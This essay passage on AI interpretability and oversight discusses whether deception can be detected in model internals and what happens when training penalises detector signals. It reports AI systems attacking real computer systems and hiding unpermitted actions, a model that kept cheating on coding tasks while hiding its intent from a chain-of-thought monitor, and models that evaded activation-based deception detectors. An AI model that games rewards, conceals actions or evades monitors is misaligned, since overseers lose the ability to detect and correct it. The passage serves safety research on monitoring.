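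In May 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explained why he no longer believed that interpretability was a realistic way to make powerful AI systems highly reliable. The usual argument for it is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda thought that people who argued this took the weaknesses of behavioural tests seriously but assumed that interpretability had no equally deep ones, even though its tools make errors and miss things. He doubted that anyone could reliably show that a model is not deceptive. An inspector who finds no sign of deception may have looked in the wrong place, and nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

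Nanda still considered interpretability worth pursuing, even if it helped only with systems short of superintelligence. He wanted it to be one layer of defence among several, alongside behavioural tests and chain-of-thought monitoring.

The audits since then fit his argument, because the successful ones found something that was there. But his comparison with behavioural tests goes slightly too far. Two models that behave differently only in untested situations still have different weights, so an inspector could in principle find the difference, and better tools could help one who misses it.

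In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how Nanda's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main goal used to be a complete account of how networks work, which has proved difficult. Tools that translate activations into text have progressed faster, and Anthropic already runs some monitors based on them. But the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

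The team made the change partly because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and its written reasoning is becoming less useful for this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

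This makes internal tools more urgent, but it also makes layered defences less reliable. Three checks that each miss a tenth of deceptive models will together miss only one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same models. A model that can reason without writing its reasoning down is harder to monitor, and if it can also recognise a test without saying so, behavioural tests become less reliable too. Inspecting the model's internals is most valuable if it doesn't fail in those same cases, but there is little evidence so far on whether it does.

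### Training on what inspectors see

Developers who can detect an unwanted state inside a model may be tempted to train the model not to have it. Byrnes wanted something like this, because feedback on proposals can't correct a bad motive that still leads to good proposals. Feedback on the motive itself could correct it, if anyone knew how to read the motive.

Early attempts have simpler targets. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don’t Fight Backprop* (2026), a podcast interview with Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, discusses a method that makes a model invent fewer facts. It uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, and turns their output into a reward for reinforcement learning. Checking every claim in a long answer is slow and expensive, while a probe produces a result at once. Developers would also be rewarding something inside the network, which is closer to Ought's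 idea of supervising a process than grading the finished text is.

The difficulty is that the probe's verdict then becomes part of what training optimises. In its simplest form, the total reward is

R − λ · D(h)

where R is the reward for the task, D(h) is how strongly a detector suspects the activations h, and λ sets how much that suspicion costs. The model can earn more by dropping the unwanted behaviour. It can also earn more by keeping the behaviour and changing h so that the detector no longer notices.

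The fathom network shows how easily this can happen. Suppose an inspector has learned that a large number between the two layers is a sign of trouble, and the developers add a penalty for it. Gradient descent can reduce w₁ from 2 to 0.2 and raise w₂ from 3 to 30. For a depth of one fathom, the middle number falls from 2 to 0.2, so the inspector no longer sees a sign of trouble, but the answer is still 6 feet. The middle number may have been good evidence before the penalty, but now it is mainly evidence that the penalty worked.

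Something similar happens to written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor detected in its chain of thought an intention to cheat on a coding task. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. Karnofsky had warned that the same could happen to activations.

In experiments published in early 2026, researchers trained models on realistic coding tasks and penalised them when a detector found signs of deception in their activations. In some models, the internal representations changed so that the detector no longer recognised deception. Others kept writing deceptive text but added justifications that kept the detector from flagging it.

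The same experiments also offer some hope, because a further penalty could suppress both kinds of evasion. It charges the model for drifting away from its original behaviour:

R − λ · D(h) − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this training, π is the model now, and KL measures how much the probabilities they give to the same text differ. When β was large enough, the penalty for evading the detector outweighed the reward. This makes sense, because a detector is most trustworthy on a model similar to the one it learned from. But the penalty also limits how much the model can learn from the task, and it is a good safeguard only if the original model was not already deceptive in a way the detector missed. Training on inspection signals can therefore work, but a developer would have to show that it had worked in a particular case.

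Another precaution is to run the detector on a frozen copy of the original model while that copy processes the new model's text. The new model can't evade the detector by rearranging its own activations, since the detector doesn't use them. It can still learn the other kind of evasion, which is to write text that the detector doesn't flag when the frozen copy processes it. This setup also keeps developers from rewarding what happens inside the new model, which is what Byrnes wanted to do.

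Using a detector only for tests, as Karnofsky preferred, avoids most of this pressure, but some remains if developers keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose a detector misses 10% of deceptive models, and a company whose training method always produces deceptive models tries 20 times with slight changes. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one model passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The company has then selected a model for getting past the detector, even though no gradient came from the detector. The final test result means little unless people also know how many models failed before it. A second detector, not used in training or selection, could still provide new evidence about the model that passed, if it doesn't tend to miss the same deceptive models as the first and the company doesn't start over when it raises an alarm.
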